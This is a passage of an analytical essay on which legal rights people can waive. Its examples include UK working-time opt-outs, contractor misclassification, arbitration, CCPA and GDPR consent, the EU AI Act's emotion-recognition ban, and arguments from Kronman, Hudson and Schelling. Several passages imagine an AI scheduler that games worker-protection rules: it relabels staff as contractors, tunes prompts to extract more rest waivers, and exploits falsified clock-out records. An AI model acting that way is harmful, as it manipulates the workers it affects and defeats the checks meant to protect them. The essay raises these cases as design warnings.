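The opt-out forms were useful to employers even when nobody worked long hours. Since 1999 an employer has had to keep a list of the workers who have opted out, but it has not had to record their hours. For other workers, it needs some record to show that it is complying. An inspector told Barnard and colleagues that employers wanting to avoid this record-keeping had occasionally pressed workers to sign. In the scheduling example's terms, k, the cost of asking, was only that of an extra sheet of paper, and R, the value of a waiver, was above zero even before a long shift came up.

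The interviewees disagreed about how freely workers signed. Unions reported pressure, especially in construction, while the state conciliation service believed that most workers signed voluntarily. Money was a strong motive. Refrigeration engineers at one firm earned about £50,000 a year, a third of it from overtime. In hospitals, operating-theatre staff who wanted shorter hours could feel pressure not to leave their colleagues short-handed.

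The personnel director at the food manufacturer's subsidiary with the 57½-hour week thought the hours were unproductive because people were tired. Each worker could revoke the opt-out on short notice, but workers had taken out mortgages that relied on their overtime pay, which made the hours hard for either them or the company to cut. The company believed that abolishing the opt-out would help it negotiate a change.

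### Later figures, and what workers wanted

*The Impact of the Working Time Regulations on the UK labour market* (2014), by the British business ministry (BIS), collects the later evidence. In a 2011 survey, 32% of workplaces had at least one employee who had opted out of the 48-hour weekly limit, and in 15% of workplaces everyone had. Many workers signed as a precaution. In a 2009 survey of employers, 27% reported that at least three quarters of their staff had signed, but only 7% said their employees regularly worked more than 48 hours. In a 2002 survey, an estimated five times as many people had signed as worked sustained long hours.

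In surveys, between a fifth and a quarter of workers said they felt pressured to sign. Personnel Today, a trade magazine, reported on one survey of more than 750 people who worked over 48 hours a week. About three quarters of those who had signed said it was their own choice, and only a minority had signed along with their contract. This fits poorly with the induction packs that managers described, possibly because the survey covered only people who worked long hours. It would have missed the many who signed on their first day but never worked more than 48 hours a week.

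BIS also relied on workers' stated preferences. In 2013, 58% of employees who usually worked more than 48 hours a week said they would like to work less, but only 13% would have cut their week to 48 hours or below if it meant less pay. BIS concluded that most long-hours workers had chosen their hours, which is probably right given the wages they were earning. But 13% of the 3.35 million employees on such hours is more than 400,000 people who would have accepted a pay cut to get the protection that the law nominally gave them. In theory, any of them who had signed an opt-out could cancel it by giving notice.

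The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, points out that employers appear able to make opting out a condition of getting the job, although the law is supposed to protect workers from intimidation. If so, an applicant who refuses loses the job offer, and being able to withdraw later by giving notice does not help her when she is asked to sign.

### Daily rest

British workers, like the worker in the roster example, have a right to 11 hours off between shifts. The individual opt-out applies only to the 48-hour week. According to MyLawyer's *Rest periods for workers*, a commercial guide for employers, a collective or workforce agreement can modify or exclude daily rest. The guide also lists exceptions for certain activities, for workers whose time nobody measures, and for shift workers who cannot fit in the full rest when they change shifts. It lists no exception for a worker who individually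 agrees to less rest.

If the worker who finished at 23:00 were in Britain, tapping "I agree" would therefore not make her 6:00 start lawful. The exception for shift changes might, depending on how the firm organizes its rota, but it would apply whether she agreed or not. Her union could also bargain over the rule on behalf of everyone. Unlike individual waivers, collective bargaining does not let the scheduler single out whichever member is most tired or most in need of money.

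### Contractors and arbitration

A firm that cannot obtain a waiver of the right may try to change something the right depends on. The Working Time Regulations do not cover people who are genuinely self-employed, so a worker who agrees to be a contractor appears to give up the weekly limit, daily rest and paid holiday together. The regulations partly guard against this by defining a worker to include anyone who undertakes to do work personally for someone who is not her client or customer, whatever the contract calls her. The American courts reached a similar result in the Alamo case by looking past the word "volunteer". But the firm can still treat the worker as a contractor until somebody challenges the label.

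The remedy matters as well. Davidov's *Nonwaivability in Labour Law* describes Israeli rulings on employers who had wrongly classified employees as contractors. The court made these employers pay what they owed for employment rights, but let them deduct the extra they had paid because they thought the worker was a contractor. Suppose an employee would have earned $50 an hour plus $8 in holiday pay and pension contributions, and the firm paid her $60 as a contractor. If she wins, the firm owes her nothing under this method, because $60 is more than the $58 she was due as an employee. If the court had instead added the $8 to her $60, the firm would have owed her another $8 an hour, for a total of $68. Davidov argues that the deduction removes any reason not to misclassify people, as long as the employer pays slightly more. Other judges of the same court have ruled differently, so the law there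 is unsettled.

An AI scheduler could find this route without asking anyone for consent. If its 11-hour constraint covers only people listed as employees in the firm's database, the cheapest lawful-looking roster may give the early shift to someone listed as a contractor. Designing the constraint to ignore consent would not prevent that. The designers would have to base the protection on the work a person does instead of the label in her record.

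Arbitration agreements change how a worker can enforce a right, but not the right itself. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld agreements that require employees to take their claims individually to a private arbitrator instead of suing together in court. Davidov regards such agreements as, in effect, a waiver of access to justice that makes labour rights extremely hard to enforce. Employers can answer that arbitration is often quicker than a lawsuit, and a worker with a large claim may lose little by it.

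Small claims are different because workers may not bother to pursue them alone. Suppose a firm underpays each of 1,000 workers by $300. A joint action for the unpaid wages plus an equal amount in damages could cost it $600,000. If the workers have to bring their claims separately and only 20 do, it pays $12,000 after withholding $300,000. The Brooklyn judgment relied on workers' lawsuits to deter employers, and the section of the Act that it interpreted allows one employee to sue on behalf of others in the same position. An arbitration agreement can remove that joint action, even though workers still cannot waive their right to the minimum wage.

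### Similar protections with and without a waiver

The Fair Labor Standards Act requires employers to pay time and a half for hours above a threshold, now 40 a week, and workers cannot waive the extra pay. The Act does not cap an adult's working week. The British rule does, but lets workers opt out. The engineers who opted out to earn overtime could have worked the same hours under the American rule without signing a waiver.

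The evidence is stronger on how employers behave than on whether workers benefit. When a signature had legal effect and was easy to get, many British employers collected it from almost all their workers, years before they might need it. O'Neil's bank also collected a signature, but the release did not help it in court. The law reports cover only workers who sued, however. Others may have signed similar releases and believed they were binding, in which case even a void waiver would have kept them from suing.

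Britain allows a closer comparison because the same regulations introduced a 48-hour week that workers could waive individually and an 11-hour rest that they could not. Between 1997 and 2013, the number of employees working more than 48 hours fell by 15%. BIS thinks the regulations contributed despite the opt-out, partly because hours in transport did not follow the same trend until the rules were extended to that sector. It found that the rest periods had not changed working patterns as people had expected, and suggested that the wide range of exceptions was partly responsible. So the waivable limit may have had more effect than the non-waivable one. Most employers may also have already been giving their staff 11 hours between shifts in 1998, in which case the rest rule would have required little change.

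## Privacy protections that survive a person's agreement

The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy statute, lets people agree to most uses of their data but voids any contract in which they give up their rights over it. A person can require a business above a certain size to tell her what data it holds about her, to correct or delete that data, and to stop selling it or sharing it with advertisers. Since 2023 these rights have covered workers as well as customers.

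Section 1798.192, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, makes a contract term "void and unenforceable" if it purports to waive or limit any of these rights. But the same section lets a consumer choose not to request her data, not to opt out of its sale, or to allow sales again after opting out.

Suppose a shopper joins a supermarket's loyalty scheme. She can let the supermarket sell her purchase history for ten years by never objecting. Even if she signs a form promising never to opt out, she can still opt out the next morning. In the notation of the roster example, she can leave c_i at 1 for the sale of her data, and no contract can take away her ability to set it to 0.

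California also requires a business to wait at least 12 months after a consumer opts out before asking her to allow sales of her personal information again.

Voters amended section 1798.192 by ballot initiative in 2020, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Civil Code*. The current text also voids waivers of representative actions, in which one person sues on behalf of others. Federal arbitration law can override state statutes, so this provision may not help someone who has signed an arbitration agreement like those in *Epic Systems*. This limit matters less for privacy than for wages, because consumers can sue under the Act only over certain data breaches, while a state agency and the attorney general enforce the rest of the Act.

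### Consent under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a firm to have one of six legal grounds for using personal data. These include the person's consent, a legal duty, the needs of a contract with the person, and a "legitimate interest" of the firm that the person's own interests do not outweigh. A firm may therefore be able to use someone's data without their consent.

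A firm cannot rely on the contract ground just by adding a clause to its terms. The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2019 on the processing of personal data under Article 6(1)(b) GDPR* (2019), from the board of Europe's data protection regulators, give the example of an online shop. The shop needs a customer's home address if it delivers to her door, but not if she chooses a pick-up point. It never needs a profile of her tastes to sell her shoes, even if the contract mentions profiling. Signing the contract also does not count as consent to the profile, because accepting terms of service and consenting are "entirely different concepts" with different requirements.

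Under Article 7, the firm must be able to prove that the person consented. If it asks for consent in a written document that covers other matters, it must keep the request separate from them. The person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. A regulator or court deciding whether the person agreed freely must consider whether the firm made a service conditional on consent to the use of data that the service did not need.

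A recital in the GDPR's explanatory preamble adds that consent should not count where there is a clear imbalance of power. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent conclude that employers can seldom rely on consent, since workers may fear the consequences of refusing. The guidelines allow an exception for a film crew that wants to record part of an office, provided that anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere and suffers no penalty.

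If the scheduling firm wanted workers' phone locations to see who was near the depot at 5:00, a worker's tap on "I agree" would probably not be valid consent, even if she was happy to share her location. If the firm claimed a legitimate interest instead, it would not need her consent, but she could object on grounds relating to her own situation.

Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits the use of especially sensitive data, such as health records and religious beliefs. A person can lift the prohibition by giving explicit consent, but the clause that allows this also lets EU or national legislators decide that in some cases she cannot.

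### Signing away access to one's own data

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to see the data a firm holds about her, and Article 17 entitles her to have it erased in some cases, such as when the firm no longer needs it. Guidance often describes such rights as non-waivable. *Rights of Data Subjects*, a guide for researchers from the European research organization CLARIN, calls them "unwaivable". But the GDPR has no equivalent of section 1798.192. The closest official authority is the EDPB's statement that people can agree to the use of their data but "cannot trade away their fundamental rights" by doing so. The EDPB was discussing contracts for online services, and its guidelines do not bind courts.

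A German appeal court, the Higher Administrative Court of Saarland, reached a different result in May 2025, ruling that a worker had validly waived his right of access to his data by settling a dismissal case. FAZ's *Verliere ich mit einem Vergleich mein Recht auf Datenauskunft?* (2026), a newspaper column by an employment lawyer, describes the case. The worker had challenged his dismissal and asked to see his data. When the employer did not provide it, he complained to the state data protection authority. He and the employer then settled the dismissal case with a standard clause that disposed of all claims arising from the employment, known or unknown. The authority closed his complaint, and he sued to make the authority continue with it.

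The court reasoned that a person who may decide whether others use her data should also be able to decide whether to insist on seeing it. It also held that a worker needs less protection once the job has ended, but it called a waiver for the future problematic (Meinking-Rühling, 2026, *Verzicht auf den DSGVO-Auskunftsanspruch im arbeitsgerichtlichen Vergleich*).

The FAZ columnist found the ruling convincing because it respects the worker's self-determination. But the inference from consent to waiver is weak, because people can withdraw consent under the GDPR at any time and this worker could not withdraw his agreement. The clause he accepted also did not mention data. O'Neil, the night watchman in the 1945 wage case, had left his job two years before he signed his release, and the U.S. Supreme Court still gave it no effect.

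The best argument for the German result is that a claim is worth more in a negotiation if it can be waived. As Meinking-Rühling observes, dismissed workers often request their data to put pressure on an employer, who faces deadlines, a laborious search and possible fines. Suppose an employer would pay €2,000 to avoid the search, and the worker does not want the files. If the worker cannot waive access, the employer has no reason to offer the money, since the worker could take it and request the files anyway.

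Under current authorities, a contract signed in advance probably cannot remove the right of access, but a settlement may end a claim to past data. One German state court's ruling does not settle the matter for the EU, however, and the case did not concern erasure. Whether someone can transfer the right is also open. In a case described by the law firm Heuking (2026), Germany's Federal Court of Justice declined to decide the point because nobody had transferred a claim.

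A right that people cannot waive may still have limits. Alston & Bird's *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines on Data Subject Access Rights* lists several limits on the right to access one's data, including other people's rights and a firm's power to refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests. In 2026, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a man who asked an optician for his data 13 days after signing up for its newsletter. Mondaq's *When GDPR Rights Are Used Strategically* reports that the court ruled even a first request can be abusive if the person makes it to create grounds for a damages claim.

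The European Commission proposed a similar limit in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It would let firms refuse or charge for access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) described the change to the access right as still under discussion in March 2026. The package would also require a website to wait at least six months before asking again to track a visitor who has refused.

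### Agreeing to a use and giving up the power to object

When a person lets a firm use her data, she waives a claim against that use. When she promises never to object, she tries to give up a Hohfeldian power, namely her ability to end the permission. Four agreements show how far each law lets her go:

| Agreement | California | GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm may use my data for this purpose | Valid | Valid if it meets the conditions for consent |
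| I will never withdraw that permission | Void | No effect |
| I will never ask to see my data | Void | Probably no effect |
| I drop my claim to see past data, as part of a settlement | Void on a literal reading | Valid according to the Saarland court |

The power to object is of little use to someone who does not know what a firm is doing with her data. According to Alston & Bird's summary of the EDPB's draft guidelines on access, a person who can see her data can check whether its use is lawful and exercise her other rights more easily. Suppose the scheduling app has labelled a worker "accepts when asked late at night". If she has signed away her right to see her file, she can still object in theory, but she has no reason to think the label exists.

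Keeping the power to object also limits the harm from mistakes. A worker who shares her location because of a misleading message can stop when she realizes this, so the firm gets a week of data instead of five years. But the app can still ask her again, or time its next request better, and it keeps getting her data if she doesn't get around to withdrawing.

Withdrawing consent usually affects only future uses of the data, and under Article 7 it does not make earlier uses unlawful. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that once a developer has trained a model on someone's data, removing the data's influence is technically hard and may require retraining the whole model. If the firm trained its scheduler on six months of a worker's answers, deleting her log would not remove what the model had learned about when people like her give in. The firm could keep using the model to time requests to her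 colleagues.

### When refusal has a price

People may also accept a use of their data because refusing costs money. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that users must be able to refuse data uses the service does not need and still keep using it. The court said the platform could offer users who refuse an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". That November, Meta gave its European users a choice between agreeing to personalized advertising and paying from €9.99 a month. Critics call this "consent or pay".

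Suppose the service is worth €20 a month to a user, and being profiled bothers her as much as losing €4 a month. She has three options:

- Consent: 20 − 4 = €16
- Pay the fee: 20 − 10 = €10
- Leave: €0

If a service is worth €20 to a user and she can accept profiling, pay €10 to avoid it, or leave, she will consent as long as avoiding profiling is worth less than €10 to her. If she minds profiling at all, she would refuse if she could still use the service free of charge, because she would then get the full €20. In general, she consents when avoiding profiling is worth less to her than both the fee and the service. Her consent shows that she prefers profiling to paying or leaving, but not that she is indifferent to it. A higher fee would lead people who mind profiling more to consent as well.

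The Austrian privacy group noyb, which filed complaints against Meta's fee, cites a report by a company that sells consent-or-pay systems that 99.9% of visitors agreed to tracking when the alternative was paying €1.99. The group contrasts this with surveys in which only 3–10% of people wanted personalized advertising. Noyb chose these figures as a campaigner, and the company has reasons to advertise a high rate, but the gap is still too large to explain by people simply wanting personalized advertising.

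In 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) advised that large platforms should consider also offering an equivalent version without a fee, which could carry advertising as long as the advertising used much less personal data. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Personal data is not a tradeable commodity, says EDPB*, any fee must not be high enough to prevent a free choice. Meta introduced a less personalized option that November. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for the two-way choice it had offered before adding that option. The fine was issued under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. In December 2025, the Commission announced that Meta would give users a further choice to share less data from January 2026.

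Platforms can reply that somebody has to pay for the service. If profiling brings in €5 a month per user and other advertising only €2, each refusal costs the platform €3 a month. A rule against charging for refusal might lead it to charge everyone, which would hurt users who have little money and would rather accept profiling. The Court of Justice accepted part of this argument when it allowed an appropriate fee.

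European regulators resist treating data as just another means of payment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises the EU's institutions on data protection, warned against the idea after the EU adopted the GDPR but before the regulation fully applied. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) argues that people cannot easily tell how much data they are handing over, whereas they can count money and compare prices. It adds that several firms can exploit the same data at once, and that a person who has lost control of their data may never get it back.

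California lets businesses offer consumers money or better prices for their data, but it regulates the price difference. CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define a "financial incentive" broadly enough to include payments for data, different prices and denial of service. The statute permits a price difference if it is reasonably related to what the consumer's data is worth to the business, and she can leave an incentive scheme at any time. If her data earns the business $3 a month, it could justify charging her about $3 more a month for refusing, but not $10. This limits the pressure on her to agree, but someone has to check the business's estimate of what her data is worth.

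### Emotion recognition at work and in education

A rule in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes much closer to a constraint that applies regardless of consent. Since February 2025, it has prohibited using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Firms that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, and doubts about such systems' reliability.

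Consent is not among the exceptions. Elsewhere, the Act generally requires developers to get people's informed consent before testing certain high-risk systems on them in real conditions. The legislators could have allowed emotion recognition on the same condition but did not, which is strong evidence that a worker's agreement does not lift the ban.

The European Commission's guidelines on the prohibited practices (2025) support this reading indirectly. They interpret the medical and safety exceptions narrowly, so an employer cannot justify general monitoring of stress by calling it a health measure. But they let a call centre use emotion recognition to train an employee, provided the results do not reach the personnel department or affect her assessment or promotion. The permission depends on what the employer can do with the results, which is easier to audit than whether she agreed freely.

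Suppose the scheduling app offered workers €20 a month to let it analyse their voices, so that it could send requests when they sounded cheerful. In the EU, the firm could not lawfully use the analysis even if every worker accepted, so R, the value of their consent, would be zero. But the guidelines apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The app could still infer a worker's mood from the wording of her messages, subject to the GDPR and the Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation.

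### Privacy that people may not want

Anita Allen, an American philosopher and legal scholar, defends laws of this kind in *Unpopular Privacy* (2011). She argues that privacy is a foundational good, which people need in order to think for themselves, form close relationships and keep their future opportunities open. But they may give too much of it away, especially when sharing is easy and brings immediate rewards. Liberal states already refuse to let people sell themselves into slavery, because that would destroy the freedom their other choices depend on. Allen thinks such states may sometimes also impose privacy on people who do not want it, as they do by requiring secret ballots. She considers each kind of privacy separately and does not defend every such law.

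One of her examples is the American law on children's online privacy, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. The protection is non-waivable only for the child, because a parent can waive it by consenting.

The main reply is that privacy matters because it lets people control who knows what about them. Being forced to keep a secret takes away some of that control, just as being forced to reveal one does. For example, a patient may want to publish her medical history to help others with the same disease. Allen can answer that using this control now may leave the patient with less of it later, since she cannot take the information back when she applies for a job. This answer is strongest when disclosure is irreversible and its effects come years later. It gives much less support to a rule against sharing minor details, such as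 telling a shop one's shoe size.

People also tend to evade protections they dislike. Facebook avoided the parental-consent requirement by barring children under 13. In *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age* (2011), danah boyd and colleagues surveyed American parents and found that many had knowingly helped their underage children join. A ban on what a firm may do with data, like the one on emotion recognition, is less vulnerable to such evasion because it does not depend on the cooperation of the people it protects.

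### Why consent to data use is usually weak

Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, raises a similar concern for a different reason. He doubts that most consent to data use reflects a real decision, whereas Allen's argument applies even to people who know what they want. Solove's *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) criticizes the approach of giving people notices and choices and leaving them to protect themselves.

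Some of the problems he describes are cognitive. People rarely read privacy notices, often misunderstand them, and judge risks badly. Others are structural and would affect even a careful reader. She deals with too many firms to assess each one, and the harm may depend on how someone later combines pieces of data that were harmless separately. Pistilli and Trevelin recount the well-known example of the American retailer Target, which used purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls to identify pregnant customers. A shopper could hardly have foreseen this when deciding whether to let a store record her purchase of cotton balls.

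Solove calls the problem a dilemma because overriding people's choices would also reduce their control. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he proposes that the law usually treat consent to data use as doubtful and let it authorize only limited uses. Firms that relied on it would owe duties of loyalty, and would have to avoid unreasonable risks and respect people's reasonable expectations. A loyalty-card signature might then let the supermarket send discounts, but not sell a list of customers it believed were pregnant.

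A common reply is that skipping privacy notices is sensible. If someone uses 100 services and each notice takes 20 minutes, reading them all would take more than 33 hours. She may reasonably expect the occasional bad decision to harm her less than losing that much time. She might also have agreed even if she had read the notices, and people consent to many other things, from car repairs to software licences, without understanding the details.

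This reply works best for risks that are small and familiar. It is weaker when a firm designs its requests around the fact that people don't read them, because the average harm of past requests is then a poor predictor of the harm from the next one. The reply also suggests a remedy that leaves the choice with the user. The CPPA regulations provide for an "opt-out preference signal", which a browser can send to every website to indicate that its user refuses the sale and sharing of her data. She decides once, at a time of her choosing, and does not have to read 100 notices. The signal gives her no information about what a firm will infer from the data it collects and keeps for its own use.

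## Three arguments for disregarding a waiver

Solove and Allen both worry about the choices people make with their data. But lawmakers can also have reasons to disregard a waiver from someone who chooses well. Courts may be unable to distinguish her waiver from those that other people gave under pressure. Others may pressure her because she has the power to waive. And waivers that are harmless individually may leave everyone worse off if enough people give them.

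### Telling good waivers from bad ones

In many American states, a landlord must keep a rented home in a minimum state of repair, and a tenant cannot waive this duty even for a lower rent. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman gave one justification in *Paternalism and the Law of Contracts* (1983). He argued that if tenants could waive the duty, landlords would usually obtain the waiver through trickery or superior bargaining power. The law already lets a defrauded tenant escape her contract, but she can rarely prove the fraud. Most of the waivers a court enforced would therefore have been obtained unfairly, and enforcing none may do less harm.

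Kronman admitted that such a rule also blocks honest bargains, and he thought that fairness in the distribution of wealth might justify it too. Hudson sets that second reason aside and restates the argument about evidence so that it applies to any kind of agreement:

1. Many or most agreements of this kind are improperly obtained.
2. Proving this in a particular case is extremely difficult or too expensive.
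3. Enforcing the bad agreements does more harm than refusing to enforce the good ones.
4. So it is more efficient to enforce none of them.

Let f be the share of waivers that are bad, H the average harm from enforcing a bad one, and B the average benefit lost by refusing to enforce a good one. If a court cannot tell them apart, it should disregard them all when

f × H > (1 − f) × B

Suppose 100 tenants waive their right to repairs in exchange for lower rent. Landlords tricked 60 of them, who lose $900 each, while the other 40 gain $500 each. Enforcing every waiver costs the tricked tenants $54,000 and gives the others $20,000, so tenants as a group do better if the court enforces none.

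By the same formula, disregarding every waiver can be justified even when bad waivers are a minority. In the British surveys on the 48-hour week, between a fifth and a quarter of workers said they felt pressured to sign the opt-out. If f is 0.25, disregarding every opt-out is justified only when a bad one does more than three times as much harm as a good one does good, and if f is 0.2, more than four times as much. The true f could be lower, since workers who felt pressured were not necessarily cheated, or higher if some workers signed without noticing.

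### Letting the parties prove consent

Hudson thinks the argument supports a presumption against enforcement, or a stricter procedure for agreeing, but not an immutable rule. The argument's only objection to a free and informed waiver is that courts cannot recognize one. If the parties can show that a waiver is genuine and are willing to pay for the proof, that objection disappears. Refusing to enforce the waiver anyway would override a voluntary choice, which needs a different justification.

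One of Hudson's examples is a dying patient who would give up the right to sue a drug company in return for an experimental medicine. If the patient cannot waive that right, the company may refuse to supply the drug. Hudson cites a 1988 book by Peter Huber listing life-saving drugs that manufacturers withdrew from the American market for fear of lawsuits. The patient would gladly sit through a hearing to prove that the waiver is genuine. Hudson argues that lawmakers cannot foresee all such cases and write exceptions for them, because the parties often know things about their situation that nobody else does.

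Hudson imagines a procedure for checking consent even to slavery contracts, with psychological tests, a lie detector, a six-month wait and a public hearing. He does not want courts to enforce such contracts, but he thinks the reason must be something other than doubt about consent.

Hudson expects the cost of these procedures to prevent most bad waivers, because parties would go through them only when the mutual benefit of the deal exceeded the cost. But if the landlord can save $900 by tricking a tenant, he will pay $200 for the procedure even without a mutual benefit. The cost screens out only waivers that are worth little to whoever pays, and a fraudulent waiver may be worth a great deal. The procedure itself therefore has to be good at distinguishing honest waivers from dishonest ones. Hudson assumes that it is, saying in a footnote that the procedures prevent defective consent "by hypothesis".

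Suppose a procedure passes 38 of the 40 good waivers and only 6 of the 60 bad ones. Enforcing the waivers that pass gives the honest group $19,000 and costs the tricked group $5,400. This is much better than enforcing none, so Hudson is right about a procedure that works this well. Now suppose landlords learn what the examiner looks for and coach their tenants, so that 48 of the 60 bad waivers pass. The tricked tenants lose $43,200, and disregarding every waiver is again the better rule. With these figures, the procedure is worth having if no more than 21 of the 60 bad waivers pass.

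An AI scheduler could do this coaching without understanding it. Suppose the firm accepts a waiver of rest only if the worker writes a sentence explaining why she agrees. The scheduler could try 20 ways of prompting workers for the sentence and keep the one that leads to the most accepted waivers. Counting accepted waivers would not distinguish prompts that succeed by helping workers think from those that succeed by suggesting what to write.

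A better check would not necessarily solve the problem. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a related tactic. A true statement is easier to prove than a false one, so someone who needs to prove a convenient falsehood may do best to make it true. His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he won't do it, and he only has to show the seller the bet. Similarly, a scheduler that must prove a worker is willing can make her willing. An examiner who then questioned her would correctly find that she wanted the short night.

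The law of wills offers Hudson a partial answer. American courts presume undue influence when someone in a position of trust helped to bring about a will and is also one of its main beneficiaries. That person must then dispel the suspicion. A firm whose app obtains waivers of rest always helps to bring them about and benefits from them, so the same presumption would apply to every waiver it held. To rebut it, the firm would need evidence independent of its own system, such as the opinion of an adviser the worker chose. The adviser could find out what the worker had understood and whether she feared losing shifts, but would find it much harder to determine how six months of messages had affected her preferences.

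Hudson's reply is therefore strongest for rare and important waivers, such as the dying patient's, where a hearing is worth its cost and the person has a life outside the other party's influence. It matters less for a single short night. If the waiver is worth $150 to the firm and independent advice costs $200, nobody will buy the advice, and a right that can be waived only with such advice works like a non-waivable one. Hudson accepts this result because the parties could still have paid for the advice.

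### Being unable to give in

Schelling's main argument in the essay is about bargaining, and it applies even when everyone can see that a waiver is genuine. The option to give in can weaken a negotiator because it gives the other side a reason to keep pressing, although people usually assume that more options make a negotiator stronger. If the other side can see that a person cannot concede, pressing her gains nothing, and someone who calculates correctly will leave her alone.

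Schelling gives several everyday examples. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks, so threatening him will not open the doors. A time lock on a bank vault protects the manager in the same way. Police officers who carry numbered tickets that they cannot erase can write down a car's licence number before they speak to the driver, so any threat from him comes too late. At Yale, instructors could not change a grade once they had recorded it. Schelling (1980) adds that English law once treated paying off coastal pirates as a serious crime. Pirates have less reason to threaten people who dare not pay, though the law looks cruel to the victims.

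The same reasoning applies to the worker who accepted $50 for a night's rest worth $80 to her, to avoid losing a Saturday shift, and ended up $30 worse off. If her agreement could not lift the constraint, the firm would gain nothing by taking away her Saturday shift. She would keep both her rest and the shift, even though her judgment and information were no better than before.

A firm resolve to refuse would protect her less well than being unable to waive the right. The app can't be sure that she will hold out, so it has a reason to try, and each attempt burdens her even if she never gives in. But her inability to waive the right deters these attempts only if the app knows about it. O'Neil's bank paid $423.16 for a release that turned out to have no effect, and an app that learned to request waivers in a country where they are valid might keep requesting them in one where they aren't.

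Lawmakers could instead ban threats and leave people free to waive their rights, but such a ban might miss pressure that breaks no rule. In Kaushik Basu's *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* (2007), a landlord tells a merchant that he will stop trading with him if the merchant deals with a labourer who has turned down the landlord's job. If dealing with the merchant is worth $30 a month to the labourer, he will accept a job that leaves him almost $30 a month worse off than he was before the landlord's offer. The landlord and the merchant are both entitled to choose whom they trade with, yet Basu reasonably calls this coercion. A minimum wage that the labourer could not waive would limit how bad a job the landlord could impose, however he applied the pressure.

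Schelling recognized that being unable to agree can also be a disadvantage. He describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. Both would be better off if the prisoner could make a binding promise of silence. Corporations similarly benefit from what Schelling calls the "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company that could not bind itself to repay.

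The worker faces the same trade-off. If the app had offered her $100 for the night, with no penalty for refusing, she would have gained $20 by accepting. A non-waivable right saves her $30 when the app would have pressured her and costs her $20 when it would have offered the $100 without a penalty. With these numbers, she is better off without the power to waive if the app would use pressure more than 40% of the time. Some employers and AI systems use pressure more often than others, so Schelling's argument does not apply equally to all of them.

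### The secret ballot

The secret ballot is the clearest case of a protection that works by taking a power away, namely the voter's power to prove how she voted. Suppose a briber offers a voter $20 to support his candidate, and voting for her preferred candidate is worth $10 to her. She sells her vote if he can see her ballot, but if he can't, she can take the money and vote as she likes, so he has little reason to pay. Threats fail for the same reason, because an employer who wants to dismiss everyone who voted against his wishes does not know whom to dismiss, and the voter can safely lie to him, as Princeton CITP's *Soft Coercion and the Secret Ballot* points out.

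Ballot secrecy has to be mandatory. If voters could choose to mark their ballots in front of a witness, an employer could ask his workers to do so and suspect those who refused of voting against his wishes. Schelling notes that mandatory secrecy protects voters who fear coercion but is a nuisance to those who would like to sell their votes. The law cannot easily limit the protection to voters who ask for it, because an employer could punish them for asking.

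Evidence from American elections broadly supports the argument but also shows a limit. Teorell and Kuo (2017), in *Illicit Tactics as Substitutes*, measured fraud in elections to the U.S. House of Representatives from 1860 to 1930, when states introduced the secret ballot. They found that the secret ballot, and laws that disenfranchised some groups, reduced vote-buying and intimidation. But the secret ballot also increased fraud in voter registration and ballot handling, as parties that could no longer check how the voters they paid had voted turned to these methods instead.

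Some of the decline in vote-buying might have happened without the secret ballot. *From Open to Secret Ballot*, a study of Western Europe and the American states, argues that higher incomes, education and the growth of cities had already undermined the market for votes, and that this led governments to adopt secrecy.

Bribery can also continue when the briber can't observe each vote. Schelling suggests that he could pay voters if his candidate wins, since he can observe the result. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* (2023), party workers can make good guesses about how people voted from the totals in a district with only a few dozen voters, or by noting who attends rallies and who takes the party's transport to the polls. One party worker in Argentina said he could tell how his neighbours had voted by whether they looked him in the eye afterward.

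Voters can also be pressured without being threatened. Princeton CITP gives the example of a powerful man with a frightening reputation who is known to want the mayor re-elected. Voters who suspect he might find out how they voted may do what he wants without being asked. A worker who knows her manager likes flexible staff is in a similar position.

A non-waivable right to rest lacks the secrecy that protects voters, because the firm can see whether a worker turns up at 6:00. The protection therefore has to come from a scheduler that will not assign the shift, or from a court that will penalize the firm for it. Even if the worker's agreement cannot lift the constraint, the scheduler may still benefit from changing the facts that the constraint depends on. It could assign her the 6:00 shift if the log showed that she had finished at 19:00 instead of 23:00. As with ballot fraud, a supervisor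 would be falsifying the record by asking her to clock out early and keep working.

Pressure may also move to whoever can change the rule. In Schelling's house example, the seller could pay the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. Many commitments, he writes, merely "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation". If the scheduler's designers can remove the 11-hour constraint with a software update, managers will press them to do it and may encourage workers to petition for the change. Moving the pressure to the designers can still help the workers, because the designers may be harder to wear down than one person at a bus stop, and a single decision about everyone's rest is likely to attract more attention than 1,000 private ones.

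### When everyone signs

Basu starts from the principle, accepted by most economists, that the government should not stop adults from making voluntary agreements that harm nobody else. He thinks governments violate this principle too often, but he looks for exceptions that do not depend on judging what is good for people. He therefore relies on the Pareto principle, which favours any change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and finds that it can itself justify a ban.

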